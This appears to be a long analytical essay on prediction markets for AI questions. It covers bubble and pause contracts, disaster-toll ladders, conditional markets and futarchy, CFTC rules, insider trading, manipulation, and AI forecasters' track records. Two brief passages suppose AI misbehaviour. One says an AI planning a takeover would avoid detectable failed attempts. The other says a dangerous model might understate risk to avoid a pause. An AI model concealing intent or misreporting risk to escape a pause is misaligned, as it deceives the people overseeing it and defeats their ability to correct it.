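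The price on Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* had been falling for months. It was 21% on 3 June and 12% in August. The shorter time remaining could explain most of the fall, without traders becoming much more optimistic. If the chance of a burst had been the same every day since June, the price would have fallen from 21% to 9% by 10 October. Total trading was about $2.3 million, which is large for an AI contract, but only $1,500 was traded in the day before the June reading.

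24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) restated the 6% as a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December". The article didn't give the market's rules, under which chip shares could fall 39% without meeting any of the share-price conditions for the fund. An investor who took 94% as the chance that her AI shares would keep their value was badly misinformed.

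The November sell-off had a much clearer effect on a contract with a nearer threshold. EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026) reports that the chance of the S&P 500 passing 8,000 in 2026 fell from 72% on 13 October to 6% on 20 November. The index was only about 2% below that level in early October, so an ordinary fall was enough to change the odds. The bubble contract required falls of 40% and 50% in chip shares, so the same sell-off may not have brought it close to resolving Yes.

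Other forecasts of an "AI crash" use different tests. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus describe a private bet in which Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026 and receives $25,000 if there is. He breaks even at a probability of 5/30, or 16.7%. A crash requires at least two of three conditions: OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. Share prices could halve without any of these conditions being met.

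In November, *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reported that economists in London and Cambridge gave estimates of up to 97% for the chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September. This is compatible with 6%, since a bubble can last for years before it bursts.

### Pauses, treaties and unemployment

On the day of the bubble post, Polymarket also announced a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) called this too high for investors in AI infrastructure to ignore, because traders had real money at risk. The article didn't give the amount of money or the market's rules. A "pause" could mean stopping one training run, stopping all of them or announcing a plan to stop. A chip supplier might lose a major customer's orders if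 Anthropic stopped every run, but would barely notice if it stopped only one.

Manifold's market on AI in 2026 defines a pause more carefully. It must last at least a month and come from an agreement between leading companies not to advance AI's capabilities. Anthropic stopping alone wouldn't count, and neither would a month in which nobody released a model. The same market has an option on an international AI treaty. After a trader asked whether a deal between two states would be enough, the creator specified at least three countries and a legally binding text. That excludes the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, which governments issued at AI summits.

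Contracts on laws and treaties are among the easiest to settle because signatures and votes are public. Their odds estimate how likely governments are to act, which helps companies plan for new rules. They don't measure danger, though the odds and the danger can rise together if governments respond to frightening events.

Manifold's option on US unemployment reaching 10% "due in part to AI" is harder to settle. Anyone can look up the unemployment rate, but the market's creator must judge the cause. If a deep recession pushed unemployment to 10% and AI accounted for only a few of the lost jobs, the option could still resolve Yes because of the words "in part". Economists have proposed prediction-market contracts on employment that avoid this problem by leaving out the cause.

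### A ladder of death tolls

A contract on an AI accident needs a threshold, such as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and a rule for deciding whether AI caused the harm. The rule is harder to write. Suppose a laboratory uses AI to help design a virus, and a careless worker lets it escape. AI's share of the blame might depend on how much it added to the virus's infectiousness, how obvious the worker's mistake was, and how many leaks the laboratory had before it used AI. A contract could instead require an official investigation to name an AI system as a cause. That would be clearer, but the investigation might finish after the contract's deadline.

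If exchanges could solve this problem, they could list contracts on a series of death tolls. A Manifold user has proposed this as a way to learn about disasters too large for a market to price. The proposal starts from the observation that deaths in epidemics and wars roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the death toll multiplies the probability by the same fraction.

Suppose a contract on an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people before 2031 costs 10 cents, and one on at least 10,000 deaths costs 4 cents. These prices imply that a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people has a 40% chance of killing at least 10,000. If that fraction stays the same for each further tenfold increase, the chance is 1.6% for 100,000 deaths and 0.64% for a million. There are about 6.9 tenfold steps between 1,000 people and 8 billion, so the chance of a disaster that kills everyone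 would be 10% × 0.4^6.9, or about 0.018%.

The implied chance of extinction is extremely sensitive to small errors in the second contract's price. It would be 0.08% if that contract cost 5 cents and 0.002% if it cost 3 cents. The interest traders forgo on locked-up money can by itself keep the price of a five-year contract wrong by much more than 2 cents.

The curve also assumes that small accidents and a loss of control to AI result from the same process. A single process is plausible for epidemics, because an infection that reaches 1,000 people can reach 10,000 in the same way. It is much less plausible for AI, because a faulty medical program may kill many patients but doesn't become a takeover by killing more. Suppose traders see an 8% chance that ordinary accidents kill at least 1,000 people, and think this chance falls to a quarter of its value with each tenfold increase in deaths.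 They also see a separate 2% chance that an AI takes over and kills everyone at once.

| Deaths of at least | One power law | Accidents plus takeover |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 8 billion | 0.02% | 2.0% |

The first two rows are the same in both columns, but the chance of extinction differs by a factor of more than 100. If the risk of a sudden takeover makes the curve flatten, contracts on larger disasters wouldn't show it, because nobody could collect on any of them after a takeover. The first two contracts would cost about 8.2 and 2.0 cents, which reflect only the accidents. Someone who extended the curve from those prices would put extinction at about one in 175,000, when traders believed it was one in 50.

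A ladder of markets on increasingly deadly AI disasters is useful for the disasters it lists, especially to insurers and emergency planners, but extending it to extinction adds little beyond the assumption that one curve fits disasters of every size. That assumption has some merit. AI systems vary in ability, so attempts to escape human control might fail at many different stages, and some failures could kill thousands or millions without killing everyone. People who expect a jump from a few deaths to extinction also have no past AI disasters to support that pattern. But an AI able to plan a takeover would have reason to avoid failed attempts that alerted people, and small disasters could reduce the risk of larger ones by prompting stricter laws.

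### "Disaster if this law passes"

A pair of conditional markets appears to show how much an AI law would reduce the danger, which would help someone decide whether to support it. In the first market, a trader pays, say, 8 cents for a contract on "disaster before 2031 if the law passes by 2028". If the law doesn't pass, the exchange returns her 8 cents. If it passes, she keeps a contract that pays $1 in a disaster and nothing otherwise. The second market covers disaster if the law doesn't pass, and refunds everyone if it does. The difference between the two prices is supposed to be the law's effect.

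An exchange can also calculate a conditional price from ordinary contracts. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, use the example of a war that might follow a troop movement. If "troops move and there is war" costs 6 cents and "troops move" costs 30, the implied chance of war if troops move is 6/30, or 20%.

Such a price gives the chance of disaster in the futures where the law passes, and those may have been more dangerous to begin with. Suppose there is an even chance that next year's AI models prove highly dangerous. If they do, legislators have an 80% chance of passing the law, compared with 20% if the models prove mild. The law halves the risk of disaster in both cases, from 20% to 10% with dangerous models and from 2% to 1% with mild ones. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the results would be:

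| Models | Law | Futures | Disasters |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | Passes | 400 | 40 |
| Dangerous | Fails | 100 | 20 |
| Mild | Passes | 100 | 1 |
| Mild | Fails | 400 | 8 |

Of 1,000 possible futures, the law passes in 500, and 41 of those end in disaster, so "disaster if the law passes" should cost 8.2 cents. The law fails in the other 500, and 28 of those end in disaster, so "disaster if the law fails" should cost 5.6 cents. These prices make the law look harmful, but passing it in all 1,000 futures would result in 55 disasters, compared with 110 if it failed in all of them. A legislator who compared the two prices would wrongly vote against the law, even though both are correct conditional probabilities.

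### Dynomight's objection and Hanson's reply

The problem matters most for futarchy, Hanson's proposal that people vote on goals and let conditional markets choose policies. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gave a numerical example in 2015 of such a system making the wrong decision. Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem remains even if everyone promises to follow the market.

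In one of Dynomight's examples, traders bet on whether each of two coins will land heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). When trading ends, somebody flips the coin with the higher price and cancels all bets on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for coin B. If others discover that coin B always lands tails, its price will fall and its buyers will get their money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, its buyers will win.

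Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this as a real market in which traders would learn the truth about coin B a day before the close. Coin B's price soon rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The final prices were accurate because traders knew by then which kind of coin it was. Dynomight then described a version in which the bias could last until the end. Each day, there is a small chance that the market closes and an equal chance that coin B's nature is revealed. In 200 runs, the market would close first in about 100, and coin B would land heads in 59 of those. The reveal would come first in the other 100, and bets on coin B would win in 59 and be refunded in 41. Bets on coin B would therefore stand in 159 runs and win in 118, so a bet should cost 74 cents before the reveal, compared with 60 cents for coin A.

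Changing a conditional market's payouts wouldn't make its price a reliable estimate of a policy's average effect, and Dynomight offers a proof. Suppose two traders agree about every case in which their bets will stand, but disagree about what would have happened in the cancelled cases. They should pay the same price, since neither makes or loses money on a cancelled bet. An estimate of the policy's average effect depends on those cancelled cases, but no payout formula can make the price reflect the traders' disagreement about them.

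In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices in both versions of the coin market are biased. He argues that the bias arises only when traders set the price before new information appears and somebody makes the decision after it appears. His remedy is to use the price immediately before the decision and let people with inside information trade. If the time of the decision is uncertain, he recommends opening a new market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as an option.

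His remedy works in the example of the AI law. If traders knew before the final vote that the models were dangerous, the two contracts would cost 10 and 20 cents. If they knew the models were mild, the contracts would cost 1 and 2 cents. Either pair of prices shows that the law halves the danger.

The Manifold newsletter mostly agrees with Hanson and compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a real problem that careful design can limit. It considers the coin market contrived because the new information arrives at a known time before the decision. But new information normally arrives before a decision on an AI law. A bill can take years to pass, while laboratories release models and accidents happen. An early price would therefore be a poor guide. It would be much better to use the price on the morning of the vote, though legislators might still know things from secret briefings that traders don't.

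Random decisions could remove the remaining bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests rejecting about 5% of accepted proposals at random, which he expects to give good estimates of what happens without them. A reader asked whether the market would have to cover only the random rejections. Judging by the numbers above, it would. Random rejections would add 25 futures to the 500 in which the law fails anyway, and raise the second price only from 5.6 to 6.1 cents. A market restricted to those 25 would cost 16.4 cents, twice the 8.2 cents for futures in which the law takes effect. Few legislatures would reject a safety law at random, but a company could do this with smaller decisions, such as which extra tests to run.

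Conditional markets also make the problem of locked-up money worse. In the newsletter's example, a trader thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 80 cents. An even chance of a refund cuts her expected profit from 30 cents to 15, and her money earns no interest in either case. Dynomight still wants more of these markets, and recommends treating their prices like observational statistics, which can show that two things are linked without showing that one causes the other.

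### Legal limits on disaster contracts

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US exchanges that list event contracts. On 4 December 2026, it approved a final rule called "Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations", according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule covers contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or anything illegal under federal or state law. The agency can review such contracts for 90 days and block those it finds contrary to the public interest, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). It can also add similar activities to the rule's list.

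The CFTC's new rule replaces blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026), so the old restrictions remain until at least February 2027. The states are also contesting the agency's authority. In October, the CFTC proposed rules to confirm that event contracts fall under its "exclusive jurisdiction", beyond the reach of state regulators (Law360, *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*).

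The treatment of a contract on an AI disaster would probably depend on how the disaster happens, because AI disasters are not a category of their own. A contract on chip shares, a new AI law or deaths from faulty medical software doesn't obviously involve any of the five activities. A contract on an AI-assisted biological attack would involve terrorism or another crime, and one on mistaken strikes by AI weapons could involve war. A general contract on "an AI disaster that kills 1,000 people" could cover accidents and attacks, so an exchange might have to exclude attacks to avoid a review. The price would then not reflect the risk of deliberate misuse, one of the main dangers people want to track.

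### When a payout rewards causing harm

A disaster contract also gives people who hold Yes a reason to cause the disaster. Suppose a contract pays out if a cyberattack using AI does $10 million of damage. Someone who buys 100,000 Yes contracts at 5 cents pays $5,000 and collects $100,000 if the damage reaches that threshold. If someone else's attack has already come close, she may need to add only a little damage. People who hold No have the opposite incentive, which could lead a company that holds No to prevent an accident or to conceal one.

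Large national statistics are fairly safe from manipulation. Empiricrafting points out that someone with a few million dollars could distort the headcount of a small firm, but not employment across a major occupation. Contracts on a single incident are much more vulnerable, because one person can sometimes cause the incident.

In a thin market, nobody can buy enough contracts to make a crime worthwhile. Subsidies that make the price more informative also increase an attacker's possible reward, so an exchange with deep disaster markets would need to check traders' identities and limit how much each person can hold. Stock markets, which have far more money in them, already create the same incentive, because a saboteur can bet against a company's shares before attacking it. For AI accidents, a contract on the total number of serious incidents in a year would be safer than one on a single event,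 because one attacker would find it harder to change the outcome.

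## Who sets the price, and what publishing it does

Some traders know far more than others, and a trader who could cause an event herself is an extreme case of this problem. In AI markets, the best-informed traders often work for the companies they are betting on. Other traders may care more about changing the published odds than about profit. A growing number of traders are AI systems.

### Insiders at AI companies

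OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, told staff early in 2026, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI said its policies forbid staff from using such information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. It did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell how much money was involved or whether the trades moved a price.

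Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes another suspicious episode, in which 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser. The bets look like the result of a leak, but a rumour could also have reached people outside the company.

The best-documented case involves an AI company but not an AI product. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Prosecutors say he used confidential data from an internal tool to bet on whom Google would name its most searched person of the year. According to Fortune (2026), he backed the singer D4vd at a price near zero and bet hundreds of thousands of dollars against favourites such as Pope Leo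 XIV. OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports that Google cooperated with investigators and put him on leave.

The exchanges have rules against insider trading. Polymarket bans trading on stolen confidential information, on illegal tips, or by anyone with the power to influence the outcome, according to VPNCentral's *Google Engineer Charged Over Alleged $1.2 Million Polymarket Insider Trading Scheme*. The last ban would presumably cover a manager who chooses a model's release date. Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years after he traded about $4,000 on MrBeast videos with near-perfect success, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). His employer then fired him. Parisi's *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* reports that experts now advise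 companies to write policies on prediction markets and train their staff.

It is less clear what US law forbids. In September 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They argued that his bets were not "swaps", a type of financial contract covered by US commodities law, and that the US has no authority over an Italian living in Zurich who used an offshore site.

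The same dispute has come up in the case of a former special forces soldier accused of betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation the soldier helped to plan. Prosecutors say those contracts are "inherently economic" and therefore swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). A Manhattan judge was still considering the case in October (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). If the courts accept the defence's argument, commodities law might not reach an AI employee who bets on a model release, though the employer could still fire them.

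### Better odds, fewer traders

Gizmodo reports that Polymarket's chief executive has praised the financial incentive his site gives people to reveal what they know. Insider trades make prices more accurate. Landymore (2026) complains in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* that these trades broadcast secrets to the world, which they could do only if prices contained real information. But insiders' profits come from other traders. If the allegations against Spagnuolo are true, the people on the other side of his trades lost about $1.2 million.

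Suppose a laboratory has an even chance of releasing a model this month, and a market maker offers to buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if it does. One customer in ten works at the laboratory and knows whether the release is coming, while the other nine buy or sell at random. If the release is coming, 55 of every 100 customers will buy. If it isn't, only 45 will. A purchase therefore raises the market maker's estimate of the chance of a release to 55%, and she must charge at least 55 cents to avoid losing money on average. By the same reasoning, she can pay no more than 45 cents when a customer sells. If four customers in ten are insiders, she must charge at least 70 cents and pay no more than 30.

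With more insiders, the price approaches the truth faster. Three purchases in a row would raise the implied chance from 50% to 65% if one customer in ten is an insider, and to 93% if four in ten are. But with four in ten, ordinary customers would start by paying 70 cents for a contract worth 50 cents on average. Some will leave, which increases the insiders' share, widens the gap between the buying and selling prices, and drives away more customers, as happened with the contracts on Supreme Court retirements. AI markets haven't reached that point, judging by the heavy trading in contracts on which company has the best model.

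Insiders improve forecasts of AI timelines less than forecasts of product launches, because even they don't know when AGI will arrive. Their most useful information would be about training results and safety failures, but few contracts cover these. The internal markets Abaluck suggests would collect this information better, because employees would trade with the company's money and no outsider would lose by betting against them.

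### Who might want to move the odds

Some people might accept a loss on a contract to change the number on a dashboard. Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic AGI forecasts attract funding and talent and make regulation look more urgent. A company raising money for AI could therefore gain from an early date. So could a campaigner for a pause in AI development, although the two would probably want opposite odds of disaster. A company that opposes regulation might prefer a late date, and an investor who has bet against chip shares would gain from higher odds of an AI crash. There is no well-known case of anyone manipulating an AGI market for these reasons, but manipulation would be hard to spot because someone buying to raise the price looks just like someone who thinks the price is too low.

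The simplest way to manipulate the price is to buy contracts. In the earlier automated market maker example, raising the price from 20 to 40 cents cost $288. If the true probability was 20%, those contracts are worth $196 on average, so a manipulator would expect to lose $92. The price needs to stay high only until a dashboard records it or a journalist quotes it.

On a forecasting platform, a manipulator would need fake accounts instead. If every forecast counted equally, 14 fake accounts with very high forecasts could raise the median of 27 real forecasters to the seventh-highest real forecast. A similar shift on Metaculus' general AI question, which has about 1,900 forecasters, would take almost 1,000 accounts.

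A third method is to influence how a contract resolves, for example by buying enough of the tokens used to vote on disputed Polymarket outcomes. Nechepurenko points out in *Price as Focal Point* (2026) that the price then reflects the chance of a skewed ruling as well as the chance of the event. Someone who sees only the price can't tell how much each contributes.

### Do manipulators pay for accuracy?

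Hanson argues that manipulators can make a market more accurate, because other traders can profit by correcting the price. In the example above, the $92 that the manipulator expects to lose is what an informed trader can expect to make by moving the price back to 20 cents. If traders know that somebody keeps distorting a price, they have more reason to research the question. Hanson and two colleagues tested this in a laboratory by paying some traders to push the price up. The other traders allowed for the bias, and prices were no less accurate.

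Early attempts to manipulate prices outside the laboratory also had little lasting effect. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe an economist who placed random $500 bets on the Iowa exchange, another who placed large bets on horse races and cancelled them at the last moment, and election candidates who bet on themselves at long odds to attract attention.

A larger experiment was less reassuring. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, made random trades in 817 Manifold markets and could still detect the effects 60 days later. The effects faded somewhat, and markets with more traders were harder to manipulate.

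Hanson's argument requires informed traders who are confident enough to bet against the manipulator. Many people can judge a horse's chances well, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a trader who sees the price jump can't be sure the new price is wrong. She may also suspect that the buyer is an insider. In the market where four customers in ten were insiders, three purchases by a manipulator would raise the price as much as three by employees.

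The argument is also weak for distant events, because traders give up interest on the money they bet. At 4% interest, a manipulator could push the odds of an event ten years away from 10% to 39% before someone who thought 10% was right had a financial reason to trade against the manipulator.

Exchanges could limit how much each person stakes. In the Vanderbilt study of the 2024 elections, PredictIt, which capped stakes at $850, got 93% of its markets right, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. Nechepurenko notes that caps may stop a few large traders from dominating a price, but that the exchanges differed in many other ways. A cap would also restrict informed traders trying to correct a manipulated price.

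### AI forecasters enter the market

AI systems could supply some of the missing informed traders, because they can research small markets cheaply. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports asking an AI forecaster built by FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8. If a trader could earn $10 by correcting a mispriced market, that would cover the $8 fee but would not be enough to pay a person for an evening's research.

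Some AI traders report large profits. In mid-2026, the start-up Preseen told Alexander it had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and FutureSearch told him it had beaten the stock market by 25%. He believes them. But successful companies are more likely to talk about their returns, so these cases don't show how AI traders do on average.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites a test in which six leading models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%.

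Trading results are a poor measure of forecasting skill, because a good forecaster can still bet too much or at the wrong time. AI traders also profit from speed. They can check hundreds of markets a week and make a few thousand dollars on each mispriced one before the price corrects. Preseen's founder doesn't expect to repeat his result, because the easy profits on Kalshi are gone and similar AIs are competing for what remains.

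In May 2026, people still forecast better than AI models in scored comparisons. In Metaculus' ranking, the best general-purpose models were close to the community prediction but well behind the professional forecasters. A team of professionals also beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests between July 2024 and June 2025, although one of the gaps was small enough to be chance.

The ranking left out the research software that specialist companies build around a model. Metaculus estimates that this software is worth about nine months of model progress. After allowing for it, Alexander put the best AI systems at about 31 points in July, against 36 for the top professionals, and expected the AI systems to match the professionals in about six months.

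Results from open tournaments were closer but depended more on luck. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, people came first and second and Preseen's AI came third. Partway through the summer contest, one of Preseen's AIs had fallen to 40th place, and only two of the top ten people from spring were still in the top ten. In a separate Metaculus contest on finance, Preseen's AI beat everyone.

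Fifty questions are too few to settle the matter. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to reliably detect a 0.02 improvement in Brier score over market prices. These comparisons also predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, so the professionals' lead may have disappeared.

### AI traders that read the same odds

An AI forecaster can do well by copying the crowd. On the benchmark ForecastBench, leading models in 2024 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast and 0.136 when they couldn't. The crowd's forecast is evidence, so using it is sensible, but a model that only repeats a market price adds nothing to it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore subtract the model's Brier score from the market's, which gives a model that copies the market zero. If the market price implies 60%, the model forecasts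 80% and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.16 and the model's is 0.04, so the model is credited with 0.12.

A dashboard that adds AI forecasts to market odds can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a market puts the chance of AGI before 2030 at 20% and Metaculus puts it at 30%. Three AI systems use both numbers, and each produces a forecast of 25%. Only two of the dashboard's five forecasts are independent, but they look like strong agreement because all five cluster around 25%.

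AI traders that rely on published odds can also make a pricing error last longer. Suppose they dominate a market, and each day they move the price to a weighted average of yesterday's price and their own estimate of 20%. A manipulator then pushes the price to 40%. If the traders weight the two numbers equally, the price returns to about 20% within a week. If they give yesterday's price a weight of 90%, it is still about 30% after a week.

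Different AI forecasters may also share errors, because companies usually build them on the same few leading models. Alexander asked two of them about a US–China treaty to slow AI, with checks on data centre activity. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement is putting much of its money into such a treaty, remains hopeful. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI forecasters have been shown to be accurate on elections and wars, but not yet on events this unusual, and that AI experts have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters. He also admits that it looks bad to reject AI forecasts the first time they conflict with his view. The two systems' agreement is only modest evidence against him, since both could have made the same mistake.

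Using AI models to forecast AI also creates a conflict of interest, because the company that trains a model may gain or lose from its predictions about AGI or the dangers of AGI. The company could bias those predictions on purpose, or the model could pick up the company's optimism from its training data. Comparing models from rival companies would help expose one company's bias, but not a bias that the whole industry shares. A dangerous model might also understate the risk to avoid a pause in AI development.

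### When published odds change the outcome

Even an accurate price can change the event it predicts. Nechepurenko describes published odds as a focal point, something people can coordinate around because everyone knows that others have seen it. Donors who privately doubt a candidate may do nothing until a public fall in the odds shows them that others share their doubts. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to 50% by the next day. Donors and party officials could then react to the odds as well as the debate. Nobody knows how much difference the odds made, because the same people were also reading polls and talking to one another. Nechepurenko acknowledges that the size of the effect is an open question.

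Publishing the odds can also make an event less likely. On the day of the Brexit referendum, betting markets gave Remain about a 75% chance, which may have made some of its supporters complacent. But a forecast of 75% should be wrong a quarter of the time anyway, so Remain's loss doesn't show that the odds affected the vote.

Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling. The semiconductor industry built its shared plans around that trend. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with the curve. A forecast of early AGI could similarly attract investment that brings AGI closer, or lead to laws that delay it.

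Suppose AGI would have a 24% chance of arriving before 2030 if nobody published any odds, and every 10 points of published odds attract enough investment to raise that chance by 2 points. The only forecast that would be correct once published is 30%, because 24 + 0.2 × 30 = 30. If every 10 points instead led to restrictions that lowered the chance by 2 points, the correct forecast would be 20%.

The same effect can make disaster odds look too reassuring. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 12% if nobody responds to the odds, and each percentage point of published odds prompts precautions that remove half a point of risk. A sound market would show 8%, because 12 − 0.5 × 8 = 8. Someone who decides that 8% is too low to justify precautions has missed that the risk is that low only if people take them. Requiring regulators to order a pause when the odds reach a fixed level would make this worse,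 because the pause could make those odds wrong as soon as it began.

Nechepurenko finds the strongest evidence for such feedback in finance, where the people who read the odds also help determine the outcome. Among AI contracts, the one on the AI bubble bursting comes closest to this situation. If its odds jumped from 6% to 40%, some investors might sell chip shares, and a large enough fall in those shares would help the contract resolve as Yes. Odds on an AGI date would have to affect the outcome more slowly, through funding and laws. Institutions have mostly ignored such forecasts so far, so the effect is probably still small.

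Prices can also get the most attention when they are least reliable. Nechepurenko argues that Polymarket's 2024 presidential market had its greatest influence from June to August, when a small trade could still move the price a lot. The effect of a given trade on the price fell by more than 90% as the election approached. An AGI market might get the most attention just after a surprising model release, before many traders have joined.

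Some of the jumps that attract attention soon reverse. Trump's odds rose by 11.1 points after the June debate but were only 2 points above their starting level four hours later. After the attempt to assassinate him in July, they rose by 10.9 points and stayed there. Nechepurenko proposes a Signal Credibility Index to distinguish lasting moves from brief ones. It multiplies measures of how well the move lasts, how one-sided the trading is and how widely it is spread among traders. The assassination attempt scores about 0.68 and the debate about 0.15, but Nechepurenko had no direct data on the third measure and assumed a moderate value. One-sided buying also raises the score, and a manipulator with several accounts could produce it. It would be simpler for a dashboard to wait a few hours before highlighting a jump.

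When exchanges disagree, their odds work less well as a focal point, because people don't know which number others are using. A dashboard that shows one AGI year gives investors and regulators a single number to coordinate around, even when the forecasts behind it are far apart.

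## How each method has done on AI questions that have resolved

Past accuracy is a limited guide to choosing between conflicting AI forecasts, because the record is short and the different methods have rarely forecast the same event at the same time. In most of the large misses so far, forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The tournament rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether good short-range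 forecasters held particular views about long-range dangers. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

| What AI did well on | Experts | Superforecasters |
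|---|---:|---:|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each result counts as a Yes, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

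Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because experts did worse on climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both climate technology and AI, but this made them less wrong only about AI.

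Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI tests. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, though not enough to beat the trend rule. This improvement gives some support to combining forecasts, as Metaculus does.

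The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the results don't show whose estimate of AI danger to trust.

The report also didn't score market prices, so it can't show whether traders would have done better. For the Olympiad, the closest comparison is with the February 2022 forecasts by Christiano (8%) and Yudkowsky (more than 16%), because Manifold's 70% reflected more than two further years of progress. Schwarz's analysis in Asterisk did score Kalshi and Polymarket, but across all subjects.

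### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasters did better over shorter periods. At about the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people where AI would stand at the end of the year, and 421 of them answered. Most had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI later compared their forecasts of five benchmarks with the results:

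| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches the performance of human experts. The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which the survey didn't list until some weeks after it opened, so early respondents probably started from lower scores.

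Epoch AI judged the median forecasts mostly good, except on Cybench. Its reviewer suspected from the respondents' written reasons that many hadn't extended the existing trend, and that some expected laboratories to keep quiet about high scores on a test of hacking skill. The reviewer also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, based on a result of 66.3%, but that result has since been corrected to 72.6%, which makes the forecast nearly 13 points too low. The RE-Bench forecast may also have been too low, because the result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and two other strong models had not been tested.

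Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Like the 2022 tournament, the survey therefore gives little reason to prefer one group's long-range views over another's.

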